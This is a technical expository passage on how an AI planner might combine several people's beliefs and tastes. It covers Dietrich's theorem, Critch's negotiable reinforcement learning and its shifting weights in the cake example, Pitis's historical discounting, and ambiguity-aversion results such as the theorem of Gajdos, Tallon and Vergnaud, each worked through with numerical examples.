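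Unlike geometric averaging, linear averaging gives an event the same probability however finely the states are divided. Suppose Ana and Ben each give a probability of 0.5 that a headache is serious. The developer then splits "serious" into infection and injury. Ana gives these 0.4 and 0.1, and Ben gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric averages are 0.5 for harmless and 0.2 for each serious cause. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the probability that the headache is serious drops from 0.5 to about 0.44, even though neither person has changed their mind about it. The linear average stays at 0.5.

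One argument for linear averaging starts from a Pareto condition for beliefs: if everyone considers two events equally likely, the planner must too. The geometric planner above violated this condition, since both people considered "serious" and "harmless" equally likely. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) proves that conditions of this kind lead to linear averaging even in infinite populations and when people can't compare some events.

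Dietrich accepts that stability under finer descriptions matters in practice for anyone building a planner, but doubts that linear averaging provides it. Listing more possible causes tends to change people's estimates, and their linear average will change too.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asks which rules allow a group to behave as a fully rational agent, both at a given moment and as it learns. The theorem concerns rules that turn any combination of people's beliefs into preferences for the planner, as long as at least one state has a positive probability for everybody. People's tastes stay fixed. It has four premises:

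- Everyone, including the planner, maximises subjective expected utility.
- When everyone learns that an event has occurred, the planner's new preferences are its old ones conditional on that event.
- When everyone holds the same probabilities for all events, the planner is indifferent between any two acts if everyone else is.
- Small changes in people's preferences don't make the planner's preferences jump.

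With any finite number of states except two, a rule satisfies these premises if and only if the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted geometric average of theirs. The weights on people's probabilities are zero or positive and add up to 1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, ruling out negative weights on people's utilities requires a stronger Pareto condition.

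The utility formula follows from Harsanyi's theorem when people share all their beliefs. Learning that an event has occurred changes the planner's probabilities but not its utilities, so the formula must also hold when beliefs differ.

To see how beliefs combine, suppose everyone learns that the true state is either s or t. Their beliefs then consist only of their odds between those two states, so the planner's odds between s and t can depend only on those odds. The planner's odds of s against t must also equal its odds of s against a third state r, multiplied by its odds of r against t. The only continuous rules that meet both conditions raise each person's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results. If everyone holds the same odds, the planner must share them, so the powers add up to 1.

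This reasoning requires at least three states. With only two, learning an event either identifies the true state or gives the group no new information, so linear averaging also passes the test. The diet example has four states, because each state specifies both whether the diet works and what the trial reports.

Dietrich's planner doesn't preserve some agreements that Gilboa and colleagues would keep. When Ana and Ben both thought a serious headache had a probability of 0.5, the geometric planner could assign it 0.44, which violates the restricted Pareto condition. Dietrich conjectures that any continuous rule meeting both sets of requirements would have to take all its beliefs from one person.

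A planner can avoid the choice if it averages people's beliefs linearly once and then updates by Bayes' rule without consulting their beliefs again. In the diet example, the planner's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.90. This is still a linear average of Ana's and Ben's updated beliefs, but Ana's weight has grown from 0.5 to 0.74 because she gave the favourable report a probability of 0.74 and Ben gave it only 0.26. Giving more weight to people who predict accurately seems reasonable. The method violates Dietrich's framework only because the planner's beliefs now depend on the group's history as well as on what people currently believe. That may be acceptable for an AI that can keep records.

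Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, questions whether a cautious planner should average people's beliefs. The planner in this model suspects that people's beliefs are distorted, and it allows that the truth may lie some distance from whichever beliefs it uses. It may use any mixture of people's beliefs, but it always chooses one person's. Mudekereza attributes this to the planner's view that an average is a statistical artefact, with less knowledge behind it than any of the forecasts that went into it. But if the planner relies on a single forecaster, the best one available may be the AI.

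### Using the AI's own probabilities

Pivato and Tchouante object to any theorem that determines how to combine both tastes and beliefs. They treat the weight given to each person's interests as an ethical question, but the probability of an infection as a factual one, where the best way to combine opinions depends on who knows what. They therefore look for Pareto conditions that require the planner to add utilities but don't constrain its beliefs.

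The simpler of their two conditions applies only to events on which the planner shares everyone's probabilities. If Ana, Ben and the AI all think a coin is fair, the AI must follow Ana and Ben's unanimous preferences about bets on it. If Ana and Ben both give an infection a probability of 0.25 and the AI gives it 0.9, the condition doesn't apply to bets on the infection. Under some technical assumptions, the condition is enough to make the planner's utility a weighted sum of people's utilities, with no negative weights.

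Their other condition uses bets on events such as a late decimal digit of tomorrow's exact temperature being 7. People with very different forecasts will all give this a probability close to one in ten, and they agree more closely the later the digit. Learning more about the weather hardly changes these probabilities, so complementary ignorance can't create the agreement. Unanimous preferences about these bets therefore depend only on tastes, not forecasts, and respecting them doesn't restrict the planner's own forecasts.

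An AI could then value an act f at

the sum over all states s of q(s) × (w1·u1(f(s)) + ... + wn·un(f(s)))

where q is the AI's own probability. People supply the tastes and the AI supplies the forecast. Most people want an assistant's advice as a means to something else, such as getting well, which strengthens Pitis's case for relying on a better-informed AI.

The drawback is that the AI will sometimes overrule everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben both think a headache is harmless with probability 0.95. Both still assign a utility of 1 to recovery at home, 0.8 to a visit to the doctor and 0 to late treatment. They therefore prefer plain advice, with an expected utility of 0.95, to a referral, with 0.8. The AI puts the probability at 0.6, which lowers the expected utility of plain advice to 0.6, so it recommends the referral.

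This agreement isn't spurious, because Ana and Ben share both their tastes and their beliefs. Even Dietrich's very weak condition requires the planner to adopt their probabilities, so only the quality of the AI's forecast can justify overruling them. If the AI's figure of 0.6 is correct, following Ana and Ben lowers each one's expected utility by 0.2. If their figure of 0.95 is correct, overruling them lowers it by 0.15. Assuming one of the two figures must be right, overruling them is worthwhile only when the AI's figure has more than about a 43% chance of being correct.

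The conflict is general. Pivato and Tchouante consider acts with only two possible outcomes, such as recovery and illness, that everyone ranks the same way. If the planner has to respect unanimous preferences among such acts, its probabilities must be a weighted average of people's. An AI whose probabilities aren't such an average will act against a unanimous preference in some possible choice, even when nobody's tastes conflict. A similar result holds for people with imprecise beliefs.

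A developer could soften this by having the AI explain its evidence before it acts. If Ana and Ben find the evidence convincing, they will prefer the referral themselves. If they don't, the AI could treat its forecast as one opinion among several. If its forecast gets half the weight in a geometric average, its 0.6 and their 0.95 combine to about 0.84, which still favours plain advice. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give the AI's forecast, preferably based on its record on similar questions.

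### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea that an AI should serve people's wishes using better information than they have is an old one in AI safety. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

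Replacing people's beliefs with the AI's carries out the "knew more" part of Yudkowsky's proposal and leaves their tastes unchanged. Ana and Ben supported the list of warning signs for opposite reasons, so their wishes would no longer cohere once they knew the list's effect. A planner that adds utilities would still reach a decision, but Yudkowsky's proposal gives the AI much less to act on when extrapolated wishes conflict.

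The larger difference is that extrapolation can also change tastes. In the models above, new information changes probabilities but not utilities. But people sometimes come to want different things as they learn, and an AI that tried to anticipate this would have to predict preferences that nobody yet holds. We can check its forecast about a headache against what happens to patients, but we have no similar check on its forecast of what Ana would value after years of reflection.

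### Separating tastes from beliefs

Even the modest version needs to know people's utilities for outcomes, and raters usually compare answers. Suppose a developer could measure exactly how much better Ana considers plain advice than a referral, and the difference is 0.15 on a scale where recovery at home is 1 and late treatment is 0. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Ana's probability that the headache is harmless | Her utility for a doctor's visit | Best answer if the AI's probability is 0.6 |
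|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, and doesn't much mind doctors | 0.95 | 0.8 | Referral |
| Less confident, and dislikes doctors | 0.7 | 0.55 | Plain advice |

A reward model fitted to Ana's comparisons between these answers would be the same in both cases, even though the AI should give opposite answers. If the AI guesses wrong about her tastes, a perfect forecast won't help. It may also count her beliefs twice, once by mistaking them for tastes and again if it also gives them weight in its forecast.

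More comparisons would help only if the developer could rule out state-dependent utilities, which prevent choices from revealing beliefs. Dietrich notes that this difficulty makes some people warier of the Pareto principle, because any agreement might conceal a conflict of beliefs, but leads others, including Sprumont, to return to the full principle.

The developer could instead ask Ana to judge outcomes directly. It could describe a headache that proved harmless after a visit to the doctor, and ask what chance of late treatment she would accept to avoid that visit. If she would accept a chance of up to 0.2, the visit has a utility of 0.8 for her, whatever she believes about headaches in general. This takes more effort than picking the better of two answers, and it works only for consequences that the developer has thought to describe.

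## Policies that settle bets between people

A developer has to separate Ana's tastes from her beliefs only if the AI will replace her beliefs with its own. If the AI judges each option by her own expected utility, the developer doesn't need to find out why she prefers plain advice to a referral. A planner that uses each person's own expected utility can always respect ex ante unanimity, as long as it gives up evaluating options for everyone with a single set of beliefs.

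Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out how such a planner must behave when it acts and learns over time. Two parties, perhaps a couple buying a household robot or two nations sharing a powerful AI, agree on a policy before the machine starts. They have different utilities and different beliefs about what the machine will observe. Critch wants to make agreement easier, because parties who can't agree may build rival machines. He looks for policies that are Pareto optimal when each party evaluates them by its own beliefs.

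### How the weights shift

Suppose the machine can pick between two policies at random before it starts, then keep to the one it picked. Each person's expected utility from this mixture is the average of their expected utilities from the two policies, weighted by each policy's chance of being picked. If we plot every policy as a point, with one person's expected utility on each axis, mixing lets the machine reach any point on the line segment between two policies. The attainable points therefore form a convex shape, one without dents.

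A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape. A straight line can touch the shape at that point and leave all the other policies on or below it. The slope of the line gives two weights, neither of them negative, for which the policy maximises

w1·E1[U1] + w2·E2[U2]

Here E1 is an expectation under the first person's beliefs, and E2 is one under the second person's.

To see what the machine should do after an observation, we can split each expectation by what the machine might observe. The formula then equals

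the sum over all observations o of (w1·P1(o)·E1[U1 | o] + w2·P2(o)·E2[U2 | o])

where P1(o) is the probability that the first person gave to o, and E1[U1 | o] is that person's expected utility once o has occurred. What the machine does after one observation affects only that observation's term, so it can maximise each term separately. After observing o, it therefore acts as if the weights were w1·P1(o) and w2·P2(o). Every later observation multiplies them again, and the person who predicts better gains influence.

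If both people hold the same beliefs, their weights always change by the same factor, which makes no difference to the ranking. The machine then maximises Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

### The cake

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. The robot's sensors will show the cake with a red or a green tint, and neither person cares which. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

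Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it sees red and gives Bob the whole cake if it sees green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Sharing the cake is worth only 20 to each, so both prefer the bet.

With equal starting weights, a red reading shifts them to 9:1 in Alice's favour. On weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving her the whole cake scores 27, sharing scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. A green reading does the reverse. In general, the robot gives someone the whole cake when that person's weight is more than twice the other's. Other starting weights lead to other Pareto-optimal policies:

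| Alice's starting weight, if the two add up to 1 | After red | After green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Share | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Share | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

A robot that keeps the same weights after seeing the cake can't carry out the bet, and it is worse than the bet for at least one of Alice and Bob. Whatever the cake's colour, Bob gets all of it if Alice's weight is below one third, they share it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and Alice gets all of it if her weight is above two thirds. At exactly one third, sharing ties with giving Bob the whole cake, so the robot could let the colour break the tie. But Alice would still never get more than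 half, so she can't expect more than 20. The same holds for Bob at two thirds.

Alice and Bob can both welcome the shifting weights because each expects to gain from them. Alice believes she has a 90% chance of ending up with 0.9 of the total weight and a 10% chance of 0.1, an average of 0.82. Bob expects the same for himself.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

The impossibility theorem applies to planners with one utility function and one belief, and Critch's robot has neither in the required sense. It gives Alice's cake nine times the weight of Bob's after a red reading, and Bob's nine times the weight of Alice's after a green one, even though the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys cake. It resembles the planner with state-dependent utilities that Chambers and Hayashi showed to be possible.

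The robot can still plan coherently. In his proof, Critch imagines a hidden coin that lands on Alice with probability w1 and on Bob with probability w2. If it lands on Alice, the world works as she believes and the robot should maximise her utility function, and likewise for Bob. In this imaginary problem, the robot is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and the shifting weights are its beliefs about the coin, updated by Bayes' rule. Standard planning methods can therefore find the policy.

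Taken literally, the coin would mean that a robot can learn whose values are correct by looking at the colour of a cake. Critch calls this reading a bit unnatural because it ties what ought to happen to what is true. But he suggests that something similar may happen in people who feel they have answered a moral question by observing the world.

### Whether the planner should allow the bet

The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while sharing produces 40. A planner that weights Alice and Bob equally and has a single belief about the colour would therefore share the cake, whatever that belief is. Alice and Bob's agreement to bet is the kind that Mongin calls spurious. A planner that follows Critch's formula with equal weights would approve the duel for the same reason it approves the bet.

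Two tests from economics reject the bet without deciding who is right about the colour. Gilboa and colleagues' test, no-betting Pareto dominance, counts a unanimous preference only if one belief could justify it for everyone. Alice gains from the bet only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one third, so no single belief could justify the bet for both of them.

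Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) call an allocation belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of people's beliefs. If red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each person and sharing is worth 20. If Alice is right that red has a 90% chance, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A lottery with a 70% chance of giving her everything and a 30% chance of sharing would also be worth 27 to her, but 6 to Bob. Similar improvements exist for every probability of red between 50% and 90%.

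Critch's argument applies whether or not the bet is good for society. The parties are negotiating over a machine they may decide not to build, and if some bet would please them both, they will want it in the policy. Their consent is a reason to honour the deal, but a developer choosing an alignment target usually acts for people who never negotiated anything.

The formula also leaves out any information the machine has. If the robot's maker has found that its sensors show red and green equally often, Alice and Bob would each be better off sharing, but the Pareto-optimal policy still makes the bet. Pitis prefers a single set of probabilities for this reason.

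### Influence over time

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the theorem again with a cake that really is red or green, and stresses that the bet can depend on something irrelevant to the decision. It compares the machine to a person who settles a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Jackson's birth year matters to that person's decision only because of the bet.

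Small differences in accuracy compound. Suppose a robot sees each day whether it rains. Alice always gives rain a 60% chance, Bob always gives it 50%, and it rains on 60% of days. Each rainy day multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.8. If their weights start equal, hers is about 7.5 times his after 100 days and more than 1,500 times his after a year. Bob then has almost no say in what the robot does, even in matters unrelated to rain.

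Economists had found a similar pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, beliefs and discount factors alone determine whose consumption survives in the long run. This means that an AI serving the public would gradually stop counting the interests of badly informed people. Critch's planner can't give more weight to one person's forecasts than another's while still weighting their interests equally, whereas a planner that averages beliefs and tastes separately can.

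Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea on a small grid. One party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves, the second party's weight relative to the first had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about a sixth of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero and could never recover.

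Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing party's expected reward at each point by simulating 100 runs from there under that party's beliefs. The expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. At that moment the losing party has a strong reason to switch the agent off. Critch and Russell accept that their approach works only if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. The experiment shows the mechanism at work in a very simple setting, with hand-written beliefs and goals.

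### Agreeing on the terms

Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs (each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows, and so on) and still disagree after taking those beliefs into account. If Alice thinks that Bob expects green because he has tested the sensors, she should change her mind before she bets. Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for what Bob knows, but leaves open how this trade would work.

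Pareto optimality also doesn't depend on what the parties could get without an agreement. Suppose Alice could get 28 by herself. The bet is worth less than that to her, but a coin toss between the bet and the policy in the next row of the table is worth 28 to her and 22.5 to Bob. The starting weights that allow this toss, 9 to 2 in Alice's favour, also allow either policy by itself, because the toss and both policies have the same weighted sum. The parties therefore have to agree on more than the weights.

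The last difficulty is that people can gain by misstating their beliefs, though a reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* thought they would have no reason to, since the method rewards accurate predictions. In the cake example, suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob is honest, but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. The weights become 5:1 in her favour after red and 9:5 in Bob's favour after green. She still gets the whole cake after red, but the robot now shares it after green. By her real beliefs, this is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, up from 27. If Bob makes the same claim, the robot always shares the cake, and each of them gets 20 instead of the 27 they would expect if both were honest.

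Alice gains by understating her confidence, but under other rules people gain by overstating theirs. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies a society that pools people's probabilities and then makes an investment in which they all have a common interest. People typically exaggerate, so the reported beliefs are polarised whatever people truly believe. Using people's own probabilities therefore gives them a reason to misreport even when they agree on what they want.

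Another reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fairer policy to one that is Pareto optimal but unfair to them. The reviewer also pointed out that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

### Different time preferences

Weights may also have to shift when people agree about the facts but differ in patience. In Pitis's example, an agent values work and play, and each has a discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when delayed by one day. The factor is 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. If the agent adds the two values with equal weights every day, it keeps postponing work. Pitis shows that it can avoid this by multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor after each day.

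After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more and then always working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working every day scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. With the original weights, it would have played again.

The rule has the same form as Critch's, with a discount factor in place of a probability. In both cases, the planner keeps maximising the weighted sum it started with, and the changing weights describe that sum from a later point in time. Because the weights depend on the history, the reward must depend on it too.

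*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about groups that decide together how much to consume and save. Such a group can stick to its plans if the weights can change over time in a specific way. Aggregation rules that respect the Pareto principle and avoid a dictator had seemed bound to be present-biased, meaning the group keeps favouring the present more than it had planned to.

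The objection to the cake bet doesn't apply to differences in patience, because impatience is a taste and need not involve a mistake. If Alice is impatient and Bob is patient, she can have more of the cake now and he can have more later. This resembles an ordinary trade that Gilboa and colleagues describe, in which Alice prefers apples, Bob prefers bananas, and both start with one of each. Swapping makes both better off, whatever turns out to be true.

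But consistency lets the first day's preferences govern every later day. After ten days, the weight on work has grown to about 357 times the weight on play, even if the people involved have come to want more play. Pitis considers this a strong case against strict consistency over long periods, since today's generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' preferences. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights move part of the way back towards people's current priorities at each step:

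new weight = η × (old weight after discounting) + (1 − η) × current priority

The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the past binds the agent. In a numerical example, people at first want to play immediately, but over ten days they come to prefer playing once every ten days. With η at 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's preferences. With η at 0, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.64. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth only about 3% less than the best possible result by the first day's preferences, and it still gives people the occasional play they later want.

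## How ambiguity aversion changes the result

The impossibility theorem for precise beliefs depends on people disagreeing about probabilities. Agreeing on them avoids the problem only if each person gives every event a single probability. Many people can't or won't do this, and if they respond with caution, a planner that adds utilities can oppose a group's unanimous preference even when its members have exactly the same beliefs.

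### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the players don't know how many of each. A player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball, and wins a prize if the colour matches. Many people prefer the known urn when betting on red and also when betting on black.

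No single probability fits both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers to bet on red from the known urn must give red a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn. The same reasoning puts black below 0.5, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Risk aversion doesn't explain the choices either, because every bet offers the same prize or nothing, so expected utility depends only on the chance of winning. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, points out that ruling out risk aversion this way relies on Savage's theory.

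Economists use the term "ambiguity" for this kind of uncertainty, in which a person can't assign one precise probability. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones.

How common ambiguity aversion appears to be depends on how researchers test for it. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, describes the usual finding as most subjects preferring known probabilities. In the general population, people on average avoid ambiguous bets on likely events but favour them on unlikely events, and individuals differ widely. But when Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let subjects choose which event to bet on, a large majority were neutral towards ambiguity. Many of the others made choices that fitted no coherent attitude, and only a few consistently avoided or sought ambiguity. The results below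 don't require most people to be ambiguity-averse, since one such person can be enough to cause the problem.

### Four models of choice under ambiguity

Suppose everyone knows that the unknown urn holds at least 30 balls of each colour, so the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Winning the prize has utility 1 and losing has utility 0.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a person has a set of priors P, which contains all the probability distributions that the person regards as possible. The person values an act f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

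V(f) = min over p in P of Ep[u(f)]

Here Ep[u(f)] is the expected utility of f under the distribution p. This rule is called maxmin expected utility because the person chooses the act with the highest minimum expected utility. Bets on red and black are each worth 0.3, since the minimum comes from a different prior for each. A bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, so the model reproduces Ellsberg's choices. In the headache example, if Ana thinks the probability that the headache is harmless could be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.95, plain advice is worth only 0.7 to her, so she prefers the referral at 0.8.

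Schmeidler published another model in the same year, which replaces probabilities with a capacity ν. A capacity gives 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and enlarging an event never lowers its capacity. But the capacities of an event and its complement may add up to less than 1. If an act gives a better outcome x when event E happens and a worse outcome y otherwise, its Choquet expected utility is

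V(f) = ν(E) × u(x) + (1 − ν(E)) × u(y)

With more than two outcomes, the person ranks the states from best to worst and weights each one by how much it adds to the capacity of the states above it. If red and black each have a capacity of 0.3, a bet on either is again worth 0.3. The two capacities sum to only 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 always goes to the worse outcome.

Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, allow some priors to be more plausible than others:

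V(f) = min over all p of (Ep[u(f)] + c(p))

As Nakamura explains for a related model, a smaller c(p) means that the person finds p more plausible, and the lowest value of c(p) is zero. If c(p) is zero for every p in P and infinite elsewhere, the formula becomes maxmin. But suppose c(p) rises gradually, as in 1.25 × (p − 0.5)², where p is the chance of red. The lowest total for the bet on red is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, at p = 0.1. If the prize were worth half as much, the bet would be worth 0.2, which is 40% of the prize instead of 30%. This person becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, whereas a maxmin person's bet is always worth 30% of the prize.

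Leonid Hurwicz had suggested in 1951 that people mix the worst case with the best:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over P)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures caution. When α is 1, Hurwicz's formula is the same as maxmin. When α is 0.8, the bet on red is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. Someone with α below 0.5 would rather bet on the unknown urn. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues note in *Robust Social Decisions* (2016) that if α may vary from one act to another, the formula covers virtually all the popular models of ambiguity.

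### A group that is hedged when its members are not

Ana and Ben now both use maxmin, with the same set of priors for the unknown urn. The planner can choose between two acts. Act f gives a prize worth 1 to Ana if the ball is red and to Ben if it is black. Act g gives each of them a prize worth 0.4, whatever the colour.

| | Red | Black | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana under f | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
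| Ben under f | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Sum under f | 1 | 1 | |
| Ana under g | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ben under g | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum under g | 0.8 | 0.8 | |

Both people prefer g, but the sum of their utilities is higher under f in every state, so a planner that weights them equally and follows statewise dominance must choose f.

Ana worries that the urn holds few red balls, so she evaluates f with a 0.3 chance of red. Ben worries that it holds few black balls, so he evaluates f with a 0.7 chance of red. They share one set of priors but evaluate f as if they held opposite beliefs. Their worst cases can't both be true, because their actual chances of winning add up to 1 and the chances they use add up to 0.6. One of them always wins, so the group's total is certain, but neither knows who the winner will be.

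Danan and colleagues call this problem spurious hedging in a 2014 paper that uses a similar example. Ana and Ben agree on g because it protects each of them against ambiguity, but they fear opposite colours.

The same conflict arises if red and black each have a capacity of 0.3, or if Ana and Ben follow Hurwicz's formula with α above 0.75. As with precise beliefs, unequal weights don't remove the conflict, because we can scale the prizes to offset them.

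People who like ambiguity cause the reverse problem. With α at 0.25, Ana and Ben each value f at 0.6, so both prefer it to a sure 0.55 each. But the sure option gives them 1.1 in total, while f gives them 1. Like the duelists, they agree to bet against each other, even though Ana and Ben have the same beliefs.

Suppose a developer is building an assistant for Ana, who wants it to be good at medicine, and Ben, who wants it to be good at law. The developer can build a general assistant worth 0.4 to each of them. Or it can wait to see which of two data licences it gets and build the matching specialist, which will be worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. If all anyone knows is that the chance of getting each licence is between 0.3 and 0.7, Ana and Ben will both ask for the general assistant, even though the specialist produces a higher total whichever licence the developer gets.

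Ana and Ben's choices don't show why they want the general assistant. Ana might be ambiguity averse, or she might believe that the medical licence has a probability of 0.3. The developer can find out by asking her whether she prefers a bet on the legal licence to a sure 0.4. She will prefer the bet if she has a precise belief, because she will value it at 0.7, but not if she is ambiguity averse, because she will then value it at 0.3. Better information could also change which plan they agree on. If Ana and Ben learned that the two licences were equally likely, each would value the specialist plan at 0.5 and prefer it to the general assistant.

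Preferences based on hedging also depend on what else people have. Danan and colleagues describe a country that can install an expensive defence for its fish stocks. The defence lowers the catch if the sea warms by less than 3 degrees but saves the fish if it warms by more. The technology sector wants to build the defence, and both sectors think the rise could be anywhere between 2 and 4 degrees. The fishing sector focuses on the worst case, so it wants the defence too. But if a treaty let the fishing sector use a neighbour's safe waters after severe warming, the sector would stop supporting the defence, even though its beliefs and tastes had not changed.

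Ana and Ben can change their minds in the same way. Suppose Ana already holds a ticket worth 1 to her if the ball is black, Ben holds one worth 1 to him if it is red, and these utilities add to what the planner gives them. Now f gives each of them 1 for sure, while g gives each of them 0.4 plus a ticket they value at 0.3, or 0.7, so both prefer f. Someone who maximised expected utility wouldn't switch, because a ticket adds the same amount to the value of either act.

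### What the planner has to give up

The planner can combine Ana's and Ben's preferences before or after applying maxmin, or it can follow only one of them.

| What the planner maximises | f | g | Choice | Follows unanimity | Follows statewise dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two maxmin values | 0.6 | 0.8 | g | Yes | No |
| Maxmin value of the summed utility | 1 | 0.8 | f | No | Yes |
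| Ana's maxmin value | 0.3 | 0.4 | g | Yes | Yes |

A planner that sums the maxmin values chooses g, even though it considers each possible outcome of f better than the outcome of g. If it can reconsider after seeing the ball, it will want to replace g with the prize for one person, whatever the ball's colour, and Ana and Ben will end up with f after all. To give them g, which they both prefer, the planner has to commit to g before the draw.

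A planner that applies maxmin to the summed utility has no reason to reconsider, but it overrules both people. Following only Ana satisfies both requirements in the table but ignores Ben, which strong Pareto doesn't allow.

The planner could instead maximise the lower of the two maxmin values. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* notes that this rule respects unanimity but may satisfy few other axioms. It resembles MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the expected reward of the worst-off group. The rule picks g over f without violating dominance, since the worse-off person gets 0 in each state under f. But it violates dominance in other cases. Suppose one option gives Ana 0.4 and Ben 1 on red, and the reverse on black. Its maxmin value is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58 for each of them, so the planner prefers it to a sure 0.45 each. Yet the worse-off person gets only 0.4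 whichever colour comes up, so the planner considers both outcomes worse than the sure one.

### The theorem of Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud proved in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, published in 2008, that the conflict is general. They allow outcomes to be lotteries and assume that:

- Everyone, including the planner, has complete, transitive and continuous preferences.
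- There are some acts, typically those with the same outcome in every state, that don't help anyone hedge. If two acts depend only on whether an event E happens, mixing both with the same one of these unambiguous acts doesn't change how a person ranks them.
- If a person strictly prefers getting one unambiguous act to getting another when E happens, with the same result otherwise, then changing that shared result doesn't reverse the preference. This is a weak form of the sure-thing principle.
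- Tastes are diverse. For each person there are two unambiguous acts between which only that person has a preference.
- The planner follows weak Pareto.

The planner therefore values an act that depends on E at a weighted sum of the values people give it. If at least two people have positive weights, each of them must be neutral towards ambiguity about E. So the planner must either ignore anyone who is averse to ambiguity or drawn to it, or follow that person alone.

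The proof measures how far a person departs from neutrality by adding the value of getting the prize on red to the value of getting it on black, then subtracting the value of getting it for sure. For Ana, this gap is 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. For someone who maximises expected utility, it is always zero, because the probabilities of red and black add up to 1. In general, the gap for any two unambiguous acts equals a fixed number k times the difference between their values, and k is −0.4 for both Ana and Ben.

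The Pareto principle makes the planner's value a weighted sum of people's values. If Ana's weight is positive, the planner must have the same k as Ana, which we can show by looking at bets that matter only to her. The same reasoning applies to Ben. Now take a sure prize for Ana and a sure prize for Ben. With equal weights, the planner values them equally, so the planner's gap for this pair must be zero. But the two sure prizes are worth 1 each to the planner, while f and its reverse are worth 0.6 each, so the gap is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. To avoid this contradiction, either k or one of the weights must be zero.

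One ambiguity-averse person is enough to cause a conflict. Suppose Ana still uses maxmin, but Ben gives red a probability of exactly 0.5 and so values f at 0.5. A sure option gives Ana 0.4 and Ben 0.55. Both prefer it to f, even though its total is 0.95 and the total under f is always 1. If the planner keeps Ben's weight positive, it has to give Ana zero weight.

This undermines Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's solution for people with precise beliefs, which was to respect unanimity only when people share probabilities. Ana and Ben already share their entire set of priors, so limiting the Pareto principle to shared beliefs doesn't remove the conflict. Letting the planner's utilities vary with the state doesn't help, because the theorem already allows such preferences. The conflict disappears if everyone has the same tastes. If Ana and Ben wanted the same person to win, the planner could still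 add their values even if their attitudes to ambiguity differed.

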